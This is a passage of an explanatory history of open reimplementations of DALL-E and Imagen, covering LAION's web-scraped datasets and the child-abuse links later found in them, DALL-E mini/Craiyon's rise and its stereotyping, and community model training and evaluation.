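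The CogView paper also helps to explain why code was not enough. To save memory, developers of large models store numbers in 16 bits, a format that cannot hold anything above 65,504. Some values inside the network grew to between 10,000 and 100,000, and an ordinary transformer of CogView's size broke down within 1,000 training steps. Ding and colleagues first fixed this by rearranging the arithmetic. A transformer turns its attention scores into proportions with a formula that depends only on the differences between the scores, so the program can shrink the scores, subtract the largest and scale them up again without changing the result. They also added a step to each layer that rescales its output before the next layer uses it. OpenAI had met the same problem and solved it with a more complicated scheme for storing numbers. If a team had copied the architecture but ignored these details,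 its training run would have failed.

CogView scored better than DALL-E on FID when both sets of images were slightly blurred, the test that had favoured DALL-E in OpenAI's paper. Because FID is so unreliable, the result suggests that the two were in the same range but doesn't settle which was better.

Sber, a large Russian bank with its own AI laboratories, took longer. The account ai-forever published Sber's model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the upload history of ai-forever's *rudalle-Malevich* (2021) has entries from 2 November 2021 and a corrected version a week later. Wang's project page gives the release date as "5/2/21", which doesn't fit that history. In Serokell's interview *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*, Sergei Markov of Sber says that the team gathered its 120 million pairs from sources including websites, existing research datasets and classical art. Markov also says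 that Sber opened the model to encourage openness in the field, and that the team did not know why OpenAI had not presented its work in a more reproducible form.

According to Sber AI's *ruDALL-E Malevich (XL)*, the full pipeline works much as OpenAI's did, with a Russian version of CLIP to rank the candidate pictures and another model to enlarge them. The model takes Russian prompts, though users could have prompts in other languages translated automatically. Sber also trained Kandinsky, a version with 12 billion weights, the same number as DALL-E. It did not release Kandinsky alongside Malevich, and in May 2023 the project's code page, *ruDALL-E* (2021), still listed it as coming "soon".

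Kakao Brain, the AI arm of a South Korean internet company, released minDALL-E in mid-December 2021. It trained the model only on two public collections of captioned web images, called Conceptual Captions. Together they hold about 14 million image-caption pairs, less than 6% of what OpenAI had. Crowson and colleagues put the training at 792 hours on a single V100 GPU, which would cost thousands of dollars.

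Kakao Brain's *minDALL-E on Conceptual Captions* reports an FID of 14.7 on COCO, against 27.5 for DALL-E (lower is better), with a ninth of the weights. The ratings in the VQGAN-CLIP study make it hard to believe that minDALL-E was so much better. It averaged 2.7 out of 5 for how well its pictures fit the prompts, even though the researchers had picked the best of five pictures for each prompt, and many of its attempts at "a child's drawing of a baseball game" were unrecognisable. Outsiders had no access to DALL-E, so they could not determine which model was better.

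Kakao Brain also warned that people might use carefully worded prompts to generate "socially unacceptable images", and asked anyone who saw such images to report them. It could do little else about people who had already downloaded the weights.

Unlike DALL-E mini in 2022, none of these models reached a mass audience. Training them was harder than writing the code. Outsiders started on the code within hours, but usable weights took about four to eleven months, and two of the three trained models were about a ninth of DALL-E's size. Publishing the method therefore did not immediately give everyone the capability, which partly supports OpenAI's approach. Outsiders still needed computing power and data, and volunteers soon supplied the data.

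### Building a public dataset

LAION, a non-profit based in Germany, set out to replace the training data that OpenAI had not released. Romain Beaumont, who had already contributed to DALLE-pytorch, and Aran Komatsuzaki, who had already contributed to EleutherAI's version of DALL-E, helped write *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the group's first large dataset. LAION announced the dataset in August 2021.

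LAION built its dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many web images have alt text, a short description that browsers show when an image fails to load and that screen readers speak for blind users. LAION's program searched the archive for images with alt text and downloaded them. It discarded image-text pairs if the text had fewer than five characters or the image file was smaller than 5 kilobytes, and it removed duplicates.

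What remained was still full of mismatches, because website owners often fill alt text with file names or advertising. Checking hundreds of millions of pairs by hand was out of the question, so LAION used CLIP. The program computed the cosine score $\mathrm{sim}(x,c)$ for each image $x$ and its text $c$, and kept the pair only if

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,c)\ge 0.3$$

A photograph of a green chair on a shop's website might get a CLIP score of 0.34 with the alt text "green apple chair" and stay in the dataset, but only 0.15 with "click to enlarge" and be dropped. Schuhmann and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at examples. Another filter, also based on CLIP, was meant to catch illegal images.

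This left 413 million pairs. LAION published the web addresses and captions with CLIP's numerical descriptions of the pictures, but not the pictures, so anyone training a model had to download them from the original websites. LAION also wrote a program that could fetch 100 million pictures in 20 hours on one machine. As a trial, the group trained a small model with DALLE-pytorch on 7.2 million of the pairs, using a single consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. They judged the samples good enough to show that the data worked, which is a much weaker claim than matching DALL-E.

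LAION then repeated the process on a larger scale. According to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), about 300 small rented computers downloaded images in parallel, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The group started with about 50 billion pairs and set the threshold at 0.28 for English captions. For the rest, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. Filtering removed around 90% of the pairs and left 5.85 billion: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with captions, often product or place names, whose language the software could not identify. LAION released the dataset at the end of March 2022, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), about a week before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Stability AI, which helped pay for the dataset, later used parts of it for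 Stable Diffusion.

OpenAI had kept its data private but released CLIP, the tool that let others build a substitute. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that OpenAI had assembled CLIP's data by searching for around 500,000 different queries and taking at most 20,000 pairs for each, which kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. LAION's filter had no such limit, and it favoured pairs that CLIP could already match. Even so, the CLIP models that LAION trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's on a wide range of tests. In 2026 the LAION datasets were still the most common open replacement for OpenAI's unreleased data.

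Google trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M. A Google spokesperson later told 404 Media that only the first, unreleased version of Imagen had used LAION data (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023).

LAION knew that much of its material was unpleasant. Its classifier flagged about 3% of the images in LAION-5B as pornographic or sexualised. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged these images but kept them so that other researchers could study the problem, and strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. This relied on every user to read the warnings and apply the tags. DataComp, a later dataset built in a similar way, discards such images, as *Who's in and who's out?* explains.

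### Abuse images among the links

On 20 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online harm, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. The report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), followed a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had noticed a suspicious caption.

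American law does not allow most researchers to look at abuse images, so Thiel's team had to find them without opening them. Thiel described the method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The team took the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view the material, checked the matches. The team then used the dataset's numerical descriptions of images to find the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image, and sent those to PhotoDNA too. They also ran a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet in any database, and compared exact fingerprints with a list from the American clearing house for reports of such images.

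MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the dataset. The first pass found 27 matches. Checking their neighbours produced 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of these. Those 88 included only 43 different images, some of which appeared as many as eight times. Repetition matters because a model is more likely to reproduce an image that appears often in its training data.

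Across the dataset the team found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links that the team checked were dead, and people who had downloaded the dataset's images earlier may have received more of the abuse images. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the team had found, but called this a gut feeling. Fortune (2023) reports that anti-abuse researchers had until recently believed that generators made abuse images by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children. Thiel's report says that the abuse images in the dataset probably also had some influence, but it does not measure how much.

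LAION knew of the risk by 2021, when its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the group had tried to remove illegal links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". The filter relied partly on CLIP and a list of keywords. Thiel pointed out that one keyword, "underaged", is a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to recognise, and that people who post abuse images don't label them that way. He said LAION could have removed every image already known to the authorities if it had worked with a child-protection organisation from the start.

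An outsider could find all this only because LAION had published its links. Thiel suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. OpenAI filtered the training data for DALL-E 2, but it has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check the result in the same way.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. When it announced a cleaned version, LAION (2024) complained that Stanford had known of the findings for weeks or months, while LAION heard of them only one day before publication, from a Bloomberg journalist. It said this late notice delayed the removal.

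LAION published a cleaned version of its dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion pairs. Using lists of fingerprints from child-protection organisations and from Thiel, it had removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. It also removed up to 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. Many people still had copies of the old dataset and could have compared the two versions to get a list of abuse images, so LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time. There are two editions, and the stricter one leaves out most pornography. Users must now state their affiliation to download either.

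LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes talk of many thousands. The number of live links may well be lower, since LAION estimates that more than half are dead, but 2,236 is not a reliable upper limit on the abuse images in the dataset. LAION looked for exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so it would have missed altered copies that PhotoDNA can recognise. It would also have missed every image that no organisation had listed by July 2024.

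## DALL-E mini and Craiyon

Boris Dayma, a machine-learning engineer in Houston, led the first widely used open copy of DALL-E. When OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021, he immediately tweeted that he would build one too. He told Rao in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker* that he then did nothing for six months. He got his chance in July, when Google and Hugging Face held a competition for developers. Entrants could train models on Google's TPUs and get help from engineers at both companies.

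Dayma proposed a small copy of DALL-E and worked on it with seven other people, and the project won first place. *DALL·E Mini*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open software, dates the code repository to 3 July. Brandwatch (2022), a company that tracks social media, reports that the public demo went live on 30 July, just under seven months after OpenAI's announcement.

Dayma said in TIME's *Fun AI Apps Are Everywhere Right Now* that he could not have built the program without OpenAI's paper. But he told BBC Science Focus in *Dall-E mini* that he had found the paper too complicated to understand. Both statements can be true, because the team kept DALL-E's general scheme and changed most of the components.

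### A smaller design made from existing parts

The team explained its design in Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, a report on the website of a company whose software records training runs. Training has three steps:

1. VQGAN, the autoencoder that Crowson had steered with CLIP, turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 tokens. Each of these 256 tokens has one of 16,384 possible values.
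2. The encoder half of BART, an existing language model, turns the caption into vectors.
3. The decoder half of BART uses those vectors and the image tokens so far to predict the next image token.

The program then adjusts BART's weights to make the correct tokens more probable. For a caption $c$ and image tokens $t_1$ to $t_{256}$, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{256}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},c)$$

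A model that gave all 16,384 values equal probability would score about 9.7 per token. One that gave the correct token a probability of 10% would score 2.3.

DALL-E mini generates pictures the same way DALL-E does. Random sampling gives pictures of uneven quality, so for the examples in their report, the team generated 128 pictures per caption and kept the eight with the highest CLIP scores.

DALL-E's transformer processes the caption and image as one sequence, from left to right, while BART's encoder processes the whole caption at once, in both directions. Handling the text separately from the image also let the team start from a pretrained text encoder.

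| | DALL-E | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12 billion | About 0.4 billion |
| Training pairs | 250 million | About 15 million |
| Image tokens per picture | 1,024 | 256 |
| Possible values of an image token | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Longest caption | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Parts that others had already trained | None | VQGAN, BART's encoder, CLIP |

The short image code made training faster but limited the detail in the pictures. With 16,384 possible values, a token carries 14 bits, so a whole picture has to fit into 448 bytes, compared with 1,664 in DALL-E. Each token in DALL-E mini covers a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels, so a face 64 pixels wide gets about 16 tokens.

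The model drew faces badly from the start. Dayma told BBC Science Focus that it was "equally good or bad at everything" and that people notice a misplaced eye more than a misshapen tree. He made the same point to The New Daily (2022), saying that an avocado can have flaws and still look good enough. In its report, the team also attributed the problem to the borrowed VQGAN, which it said encoded people poorly because they are uncommon in ImageNet, the image collection used to train it. The team trained the VQGAN for about 20 more hours, but faces improved little.

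The first version was best at landscapes. It could draw a snowy mountain, or a beach by day or night, but its animals usually looked unrealistic. It also responded unpredictably to wording. It did well with "a logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado", but drew nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer" until someone changed "logo" to "illustration".

### The cost of the first version

The team trained the model for three days on a single TPU v3-8, a machine with eight TPU processors. They priced it at $2.40 an hour, the rate for machines that Google can take back at any time. The program saved its progress every hour, so an interruption would have cost little. The training run therefore comes to

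$$72\ \text{hours}\times \$2.40=\$172.80$$

Earlier experiments, including the search for good training settings, would have added about $1,000. Google provided the TPUs free, so the team did not pay these sums.

The total of under $1,200 is strikingly low next to OpenAI's 12-billion-weight model, but building such a system from nothing would cost more. The figure excludes the labour of eight people, the extra training of VQGAN on two rented graphics cards and, most importantly, the original training of the borrowed parts. OpenAI had trained CLIP on about 27 times as many pairs as the team used for its own model. DALL-E mini could have produced pictures without CLIP, which only ranked them, but without VQGAN and BART's trained encoder the team would have had much more to train in one month.

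The DALL-E mini team wrote that OpenAI's DALL-E still produced much higher-quality images. They judged their own images slightly better than those of DALLE-pytorch, an earlier volunteer version, but did not report a test with outside raters. The model was still improving when the competition ended and the team lost access to the machine they were using.

### DALL-E Mega

After the competition, Dayma began training a larger version, DALL-E Mega. His journal, Weights & Biases' *DALL·E Mega*, describes a network with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The dimensions he lists imply about 2.6 billion weights, six times as many as in DALL-E mini and about a fifth as many as in DALL-E. Each picture still had only 256 tokens, so the token grid was no finer than DALL-E mini's.

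Training used 256 TPU v3 processors. They ran 32 copies of the model in parallel on different pictures, with each copy split across eight processors. Each copy processed three batches of 44 pictures before each weight update, so every update used 44 × 32 × 3 = 4,224 pictures.

The journal records much trial and error. When progress stalled, Dayma lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. After about 500 million training examples (counting repeats), he tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from relying too heavily on any of them. He stopped using it at around 750 million because it did not seem to help. At 800 million he switched to storing numbers at full precision, which slowed training by about 20%.

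Dayma also had trouble measuring progress. Developers normally test a model on a validation set, pictures kept out of training. Dayma worried that his validation pictures differed too much from the training data, so at 500 million examples he replaced them with a portion of the training set. The measured error went up because the test had changed. From 1.2 billion examples, he used both sets. Developers reimplementing DALL-E could take the architecture from OpenAI's paper, but they had to make choices like these themselves because their models and datasets were different.

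According to *DALL·E Mini Model Card* (Dayma, Patil and colleagues, 2021), DALL-E Mega had been training for 40 to 45 days by 9 June 2022. At the previous year's rate of $2.40 per machine-hour, running 32 eight-processor machines for that long would have cost about $74,000 to $83,000, more than 400 times the cost of the first training run. An unpaid enthusiast could hardly have afforded that, but Google's research programme lent Dayma the chips, he told Popolizio in *Meet Craiyon*.

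Google was thus supplying computing power for an open generator in the same weeks that it withheld Imagen, partly over social biases that the open model shared. This may not have been a deliberate policy on image generators, since any researcher could apply to the programme.

### The rush of June 2022

Few people outside AI circles noticed DALL-E mini in its first ten months. At the end of May 2022, Brandwatch counted about 40 mentions a day on social media. On 4 June a Tumblr user's post about it received more than 200 shares, and by 10 June over 4,600 people were mentioning the program. Matt Laming, a 19-year-old marketing apprentice in Britain, collected the oddest pictures on a Twitter account called Weird Dall-E Generations. Its most popular pictures included a "Fisher Price guillotine", and Know Your Meme's *DALL-E mini / Craiyon* reports that the account gained 172,000 followers in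 three days.

Dayma thought the model had passed a quality threshold. It could now combine several ideas in one picture, and famous people were recognisable even when it drew them badly. The demo had also moved from DALL-E mini to the latest checkpoint of DALL-E Mega, so users saw the pictures improve from week to week. The improvement came from Dayma's training run, although The New Daily attributed it to the program learning from users' requests.

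OpenAI and Google also unintentionally drew users to DALL-E mini. Weights & Biases' *The Infrastructure Behind Serving DALL·E Mini* reports huge spikes in traffic when OpenAI released DALL-E 2 and again when Google announced Imagen. Most people who read about those models could not use them, while DALL-E mini was free and had a name similar to DALL-E 2. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DALL·E Mini Won—But Now OpenAI Is About to Open DALL·E 2*, a commentary from July 2022, also cites the lack of access to DALL-E 2 as a main reason for DALL-E mini's success.

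Published figures for the program's daily image output differ by a factor of a thousand. The Decoder's *DALL-E mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now* gives a figure of up to 50,000 images a day, which it attributes to Hugging Face. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* repeats this figure, citing Wired. In the same month, Dayma told TIME that more than 200,000 people were using the program every day, more than four times the number of images in the Hugging Face figure. The Algorithmic Bridge puts the peak at 50 million images a day.

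The team's server logs show about 2,000 requests a minute in June, or 2.9 million a day if that rate held. Each successful request returned nine pictures, which makes up to 26 million pictures a day. Dayma later told Metz, in *This AI image generator lets you type in words*, that the service received about 5 million prompts a day. That would be 45 million pictures, close to the Algorithmic Bridge's number, and 25 prompts for each of 200,000 users. These are upper estimates because some requests failed. But at 2,000 successful requests a minute, the servers would have delivered 50,000 pictures in under three minutes, so the 50,000 figure must come from an earlier period or count something else.

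Even the lower estimate is more than ten times the daily output OpenAI reported for DALL-E 2 in September, after it dropped the waiting list.

At first, each of the eight processors in a TPU machine held its own copy of the whole system, which left little memory for pictures and limited the machine to 64 at a time. To serve more people, the team divided the weights among the processors, which doubled this to 128. They also stored most of the numbers in 16 bits, but kept VQGAN at full precision because it sometimes produced black images at lower precision. Demand still exceeded capacity, so a machine turned away new requests when its queue reached 100, a wait of about two minutes. Users who were turned away saw a "Too much traffic" message, which itself became a joke.

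People could also run the model themselves, because the team had published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. By 1 July an outside programmer had produced a stripped-down version of the program. According to *min(DALL·E)* (Kuprel, 2022), this version could make a picture with DALL-E Mega in 7.4 seconds on a standard graphics processor in Colab.

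### A new name

Many users thought that OpenAI had made DALL-E mini, and some shared its pictures as the work of DALL-E. Brandwatch saw a risk to OpenAI's reputation because the pictures were crude and some of the jokes were offensive. In June, OpenAI asked for a different name to avoid confusion, according to Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Rebranding As Craiyon*. The program became Craiyon and got its own website.

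Dayma agreed without much enthusiasm. He told Al-Sibai, in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI Loves All Your Weird*, that AI researchers often name a model after the one that inspired it, and that about 300 projects used the name DALL-E. After the name change, the model's weights remained public and anyone could still enter prompts on the website.

Craiyon then became a company with Dayma as its chief executive. It paid for its servers with advertising at first and later added a faster paid version. In June 2023 it was still free, with no limits on the number of pictures or what they could depict, according to Android Authority's *What is Craiyon (DALL-E mini) and how to use it* (2023). The original code has mattered less since then. Its developers last updated it in November 2023, and an app listed on GitHub has switched from DALL-E mini to Stable Diffusion.

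### Stereotypes, explicit pictures and poor fakes

The best-documented harm was stereotyping. In 2021 the team had already noticed that the model mostly drew doctors, engineers and scientists as white men, and nurses and secretaries as women. Journalists who tried the program in June 2022 found the same pattern. TIME's prompt "CEO" produced nine pictures of a white man in a suit. Metz got only men for "a lawyer" and only women for "a teacher". *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images* (Pradeep, 2022) reports that the results for "smart girl", "kind boy" and "good person" showed mostly white people.

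The AI Incident Database's *Incident 262* collects four such reports under the date 11 June 2022. Each relies on a few prompts, with nine pictures per prompt, so the reports show a consistent tendency but not how strong it was. Two of the headlines call the pictures "awfully racist". In the tests Pradeep describes, the model showed white people by default, which is a milder fault than racist abuse. But users could also request abusive pictures, because the website did not filter prompts. BBC Science Focus mentions racism, extreme violence and scenes of real traumatic events among the uses this allowed.

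The model card calls the training data unfiltered, but TIME reports that Dayma said he had removed the worst content. Dayma told Al-Sibai that some earlier models by other people had produced sexual pictures in response to innocent prompts, and that his attempt to prevent this seemed to be working. Metz instead tested explicit prompts and got explicit pictures within minutes. The Decoder also reports explicit images of celebrities and children, but gives no examples or numbers.

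The model card forbids uses including disinformation, impersonating people without their consent, and sexual content that viewers have not agreed to see, but nothing in the program enforced these rules. Most of the public used DALL-E mini through hosted access, so Dayma could have blocked prompts on his servers, much as OpenAI did. BBC Science Focus attributes the lack of filters to the small team and the free service. Restricting DALL-E 2 with filters therefore did not stop people from making offensive pictures elsewhere, and they could do so without downloading a model.

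Dayma considered the danger of deception negligible because the pictures were nowhere near photorealistic, and outside experts largely agreed. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told TIME that she did not think any users mistook the pictures for real things. Shuman Ghosemajumder, a former head of AI at the security company F5, made a similar point in Popular Science's *The Dall-E Mini image generator's ridiculousness might be its main appeal*. Anyone who wanted to forge a news photograph could already do better with ordinary editing software, so DALL-E mini added almost no risk of such forgery.

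Blurred pictures can still humiliate someone, however, if viewers recognise the person, and recognisable celebrities were part of the program's appeal. Al-Sibai's colleagues generated a convincing enough picture of Richard Nixon taking cocaine in the Oval Office. The blurriness that protected the public from forgeries did much less to protect people shown in cruel or sexual pictures.

Dayma also argued that open access could make people safer, telling Rao that deepfakes are more dangerous if only a few people can use a powerful generator. Ziv Epstein, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suggested in NPR's *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini* that making such pictures might "inoculate" people against misinformation. Neither offered evidence. Playing with a crude generator may teach people that fakes are possible, but it may also teach them to expect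 fakes to look crude. Wider access also lets more people make fakes, even as it makes more viewers wary.

Dayma's stronger argument was that the pictures were too poor to deceive anyone. That could hold only while they stayed poor, and he was working to improve them. He also expected other developers to release better imitations, eventually with photorealistic pictures. Ghosemajumder warned that people could then show a politician doing something that never happened and build a false story around it.

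## Community reimplementations of Imagen and DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 and Imagen could make photorealistic pictures, which DALL-E mini could not, so volunteers began copying them. Phil Wang, who wrote DALLE-pytorch, started an open version of each within about a day of its announcement. Trained weights took much longer to arrive, and Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF, the first large open model built to Imagen's design, in April 2023, eleven months after Google's paper.

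### How Imagen works

Imagen is a chain of four networks.

| Network | What it does | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL text encoder | Turns the prompt into vectors | 4.6 billion |
| Base diffusion model | Makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels | 2 billion |
| First upscaler | Enlarges it to 256 by 256 | 600 million |
| Second upscaler | Enlarges it to 1,024 by 1,024 | 400 million |

Google had already released T5-XXL, the text encoder that accounts for about 60% of Imagen's weights, so outsiders had to train only the three diffusion models. Because the encoder is frozen, its output for a given caption never changes. Developers can compute the vectors once, store them and leave the encoder out of the training run, which reduces the compute needed for training.

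The encoder produces a sequence of vectors for each prompt. At several layers, the diffusion models use cross-attention to compare each region of the picture with all of these vectors and draw most on the relevant ones. Saharia and colleagues found that this worked much better than first merging the vectors into one. This may partly explain why Imagen follows prompts better than DALL-E 2, which relies heavily on a single CLIP vector. Raters clearly preferred Imagen for fit to the prompt in 7 of DrawBench's 11 categories, and its lead was especially large for colours and positions.

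The Imagen researchers found that a larger text encoder helps more than a larger image network, judging by FID and CLIP scores. In one set of tests, they trained an image network of 300 million weights with text encoders of several sizes. In another, they trained image networks of 300 million to 2 billion weights. The comparison is uneven, because the image networks varied in size about sevenfold and the T5 encoders more than a hundredfold. Still, it suggested that much of Imagen's quality came from the text encoder, which anyone reimplementing the model could download.

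CLIP's text encoder did about as well as T5-XXL on COCO's simple captions. On DrawBench's harder prompts, however, raters preferred T5-XXL in all 11 categories. (Stable Diffusion also keeps its text encoder frozen, but its first versions used CLIP's.)

The upscalers learn from real pictures that the program has shrunk, but in use they receive generated pictures, which have flaws. During training, the program therefore adds a random amount of noise to each small picture and gives the network the noise level as an input. The network learns to rely less on the details of a noisy picture and to redraw them using the caption as a guide.

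Dynamic thresholding is the paper's name for the rescaling that stops strong guidance from making colours garish. At each step, the program uses the guided noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ to estimate the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Pixel values in the training data run from −1 to 1, but strong guidance pushes some values in $\hat x_0$ beyond those limits. The simplest remedy, static thresholding, cuts every value off at −1 or 1. That prevents blank pictures but leaves many pixels stuck at the extremes, so colours still look too strong. Dynamic thresholding instead finds a limit $s$ that nearly all the pixels fall within, cuts off the rest, and divides everything by $s$:

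$$s=\max\bigl(1,\ \text{the } p\text{-th percentile of } |\hat x_0|\bigr),\qquad \hat x_0\leftarrow\frac{\mathrm{clip}(\hat x_0,-s,s)}{s}$$

Suppose $s$ is 1.5 and three pixels have the values 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. Static thresholding turns them into 1, 1 and 0.6, which erases the difference between the first two. Dynamic thresholding gives 1, 0.8 and 0.4.

Slightly more than half of Imagen's 860 million or so training pairs came from internal collections that outsiders could not obtain.

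### Code within a day or two

Wang created the DALL-E 2 repository at 04:14 UTC on 7 April 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *lucidrains/DALLE2-pytorch*. In California, where OpenAI is based, it was still 6 April, the day the company announced the model. Ecosyste.ms' *lucidrains/imagen-pytorch* dates the Imagen repository to the evening of 23 May, the day Google presented that model. A blog post, symmetricaldatasecurity's *Imagen Open Source implementation from the same developer* (2022), shows that people could install the Imagen code by 25 May, when Wang still labelled it work in progress.

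The Imagen paper made this speed possible. Google withheld the code, partly because of possible misuse, but its researchers published the sizes of the networks, the layout of the layers, the learning rates and the number of training steps. They also printed short programs for dynamic thresholding and for adding noise to the upscalers' input. Hugging Face's software library already included T5, so Wang had little to do for the text encoder beyond finding out which version Google had used.

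Other details were harder to find or missing. The main text says only that dynamic thresholding uses "a certain percentile", and an example, 99.5, appears only in an appendix caption. Wang's to-do list includes working out what the researchers meant when they wrote that they "sweep" over noise levels during generation. It also has a question mark next to the design of one of the network's basic blocks. The published training settings mistakenly give the final learning rate as 2,500,000, the number of training steps, a value that would have wrecked the model if copied literally.

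Volunteers then found mistakes in Wang's code. One noticed that the network had too few skip connections, the links that carry fine detail past its compressed middle layers. Another found a serious bug in how the program passed the noise level to the network during generation. Others worked on shifting colours and checkerboard patterns. Such faults are slow to find because the program often still runs but produces worse pictures, so someone has to train a model before the problem shows. Despite this help, one contributor, presumably Wang, made about 93% of the project's 513 recorded changes.

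Wang faced a bigger unknown with DALL-E 2, which was the version of CLIP OpenAI had used. The whole system depends on CLIP, and Wang thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful version than those it had released. Wang's program let users choose one of OpenAI's released versions, an open one, or their own. OpenAI's paper described two kinds of prior, the network that turns a caption into the CLIP vector of a matching image. Wang built only the diffusion version, which had worked better.

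Unlike DALL-E 2, Imagen needs neither CLIP nor a prior. On 23 May, less than seven weeks after starting the DALL-E 2 project, Wang added a note to the project's page saying that Imagen was now the best model and that some planned work would move to Imagen's design, "as it is way simpler". Work on the DALL-E 2 code continued.

A couple of months after Google announced Imagen, the speech-technology company AssemblyAI published a tutorial on building MinImagen, a minimal version based on Google's paper. MinImagen was meant for teaching and was not a serious rival to Google's model.

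### The weights that volunteers trained

The DALL-E 2 project produced trained weights, starting with the prior, though their quality is unclear. One research group trained a working prior with Wang's code, and its results, along with experiments by Katherine Crowson, supported OpenAI's finding that a prior makes the pictures more varied. Romain Beaumont of LAION ran the training scripts on 800 GPUs without trouble. LAION then published a prior trained with computing power from Stability AI. This prior could not make pictures without a decoder, and LAION warned users that it recreated only "one part of" OpenAI's paper.

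The decoder was further behind. Wang's first successful test used flower photographs without captions, and the project page describes the larger decoder runs only as tests. LAION eventually uploaded all three parts (a prior, a decoder and an upscaler) to *DALLE2-PyTorch*, its Hugging Face repository, under the permissive MIT licence. One decoder's folder has "august" in its name, which suggests it dates from August 2022, four months after OpenAI's announcement. An earlier LAION upload is called "1.5B_laion2B", which probably refers to 1.5 billion weights and a training set of about two billion pairs.

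These files could count as open weights for a DALL-E 2-type model after only four months. But the readme is 21 bytes long, too short to include test results or sample pictures. The repository has no human preference test or even an FID score, so nobody can tell from it whether the model came close to DALL-E 2.

Wang's Imagen project never offered general-purpose weights. The FAQ's answer to a question about pretrained models was "Not at the moment", followed by a prediction that someone would probably train and release one within the year. That answer was still there in May 2025, three years after the project began.

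The code was still useful to people with narrower aims. The project page lists researchers who generated heart ultrasound images, pictures of keyhole surgery, very large microscope images of tissue, and floor plans. They could train a model on a specialised collection, whereas a general text-to-image generator needs hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and far more computation.

### DeepFloyd IF

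DeepFloyd, a research lab within Stability AI, finally trained a large open model, IF, based on the design of Google's Imagen. The software developer Willison (2023), in *IF by DeepFloyd Lab*, noted its release on 28 April 2023. Hugging Face added IF to its image-generation library at about the same time and called it "The open-sourced Imagen" in the release notes, *v0.16.0 DeepFloyd IF & ControlNet v1.1*. Christoph Schuhmann of LAION was one of the model's creators.

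Like Imagen, IF uses a frozen T5-XXL text encoder followed by stages that generate images at 64, 256 and 1,024 pixels. DeepFloyd trained the base model in three sizes, the largest with more than twice as many weights as Imagen's base model. The first upscaler came in two sizes, the larger with 1.2 billion weights. The second upscaler had 700 million weights, but Stability AI did not release it and suggested using an upscaler made for Stable Diffusion instead.

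Ecosyste.ms' *deep-floyd/IF* gives training details and FID scores for each base model. Multiplying the number of images per step by the number of steps gives the total number of images used to train each model, counting repeats.

| Base model | Weights | Pictures seen in training | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF, medium | 0.4 billion | 7.7 billion | 8.86 |
| IF, large | 0.9 billion | 9.6 billion | 8.06 |
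| Imagen | 2 billion | 5.1 billion | 7.27 |
| IF, extra large | 4.3 billion | 7.4 billion | 6.66 |

Only the largest version of IF had a lower (better) score than Imagen. The model card for the 900-million-weight version opens with the largest version's score of 6.66, although the smaller version scored 8.06. DeepFloyd concluded that larger image networks in the first stage have a lot of potential. This is consistent with Google's finding that larger image networks helped, though less than larger text encoders. All three versions of IF used the same encoder, so their scores cannot establish whether the size of the encoder or of the image network mattered more.

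IF's FID lead of 0.61 is weak evidence that it made better pictures than Imagen. FID is an unreliable guide to quality, and Google's researchers obtained their 7.27 with much weaker guidance in the base model than they normally used. DeepFloyd published no human preference test against Imagen, and could hardly have run one on its own prompts because Google kept the model private. The scores do suggest that IF was in the same range as Imagen. Stability AI said that IF could put legible text into pictures, which most generators still did poorly. When Willison asked for a raccoon holding a sign that read "I will eat your trash", the model got the words slightly wrong.

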